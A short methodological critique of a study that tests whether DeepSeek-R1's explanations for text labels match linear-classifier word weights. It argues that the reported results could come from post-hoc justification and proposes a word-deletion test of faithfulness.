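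Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, uses linear weights to assess explanations that a language model writes. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news stories and short encyclopedia-style descriptions, and explained each label. Patil trained linear classifiers on the same tasks and listed, for each text, the five words that contributed most towards the classifier's predicted class and the five that contributed most against it. The table shows what share of these words DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned, with a linear SVM as the reference:

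| Texts | Words for the class, label right | Words for the class, label wrong | Words against it, label right | Words against it, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, 15 classes | 52% | 29% | 13% | 23% |
| News, 4 topics | 54% | 41% | 16% | 29% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 19% | 11% | 21% |

Patil takes this as a sign that the explanations reflect evidence in the text and aren't purely made up afterwards. But made-up explanations could produce the same table. If the linear classifier is usually right, the words that count against its predicted class mostly favor a wrong class. When DeepSeek-R1 gives a wrong label, any explanation that justifies the label will tend to mention those words, whether or not they influenced the decision.

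Patil also removed words from the news stories and had DeepSeek-R1 label them again. Accuracy was 85.4% after removing random words, 84.8% after removing words that supported the linear classifier's predicted class, and 87.7% after removing words that counted against it. The difference between the first two is small, with DeepSeek-R1 losing 276 correct labels and gaining 230 out of 7,458 stories. The rise to 87.7% is much clearer, but it has a simple cause if the linear classifier is usually right. Removing the words that count against the classifier's prediction makes the text fit that prediction better, so the edit itself gives DeepSeek-R1 information about the prediction.

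The removal test shows that DeepSeek-R1's labels depend on some of the same words as the linear classifier's. It doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's explanations report this dependence accurately, and Patil acknowledges that the comparison measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness. A test of faithfulness would delete the words each explanation mentions and check whether DeepSeek-R1's label changes more often than when other words are deleted.
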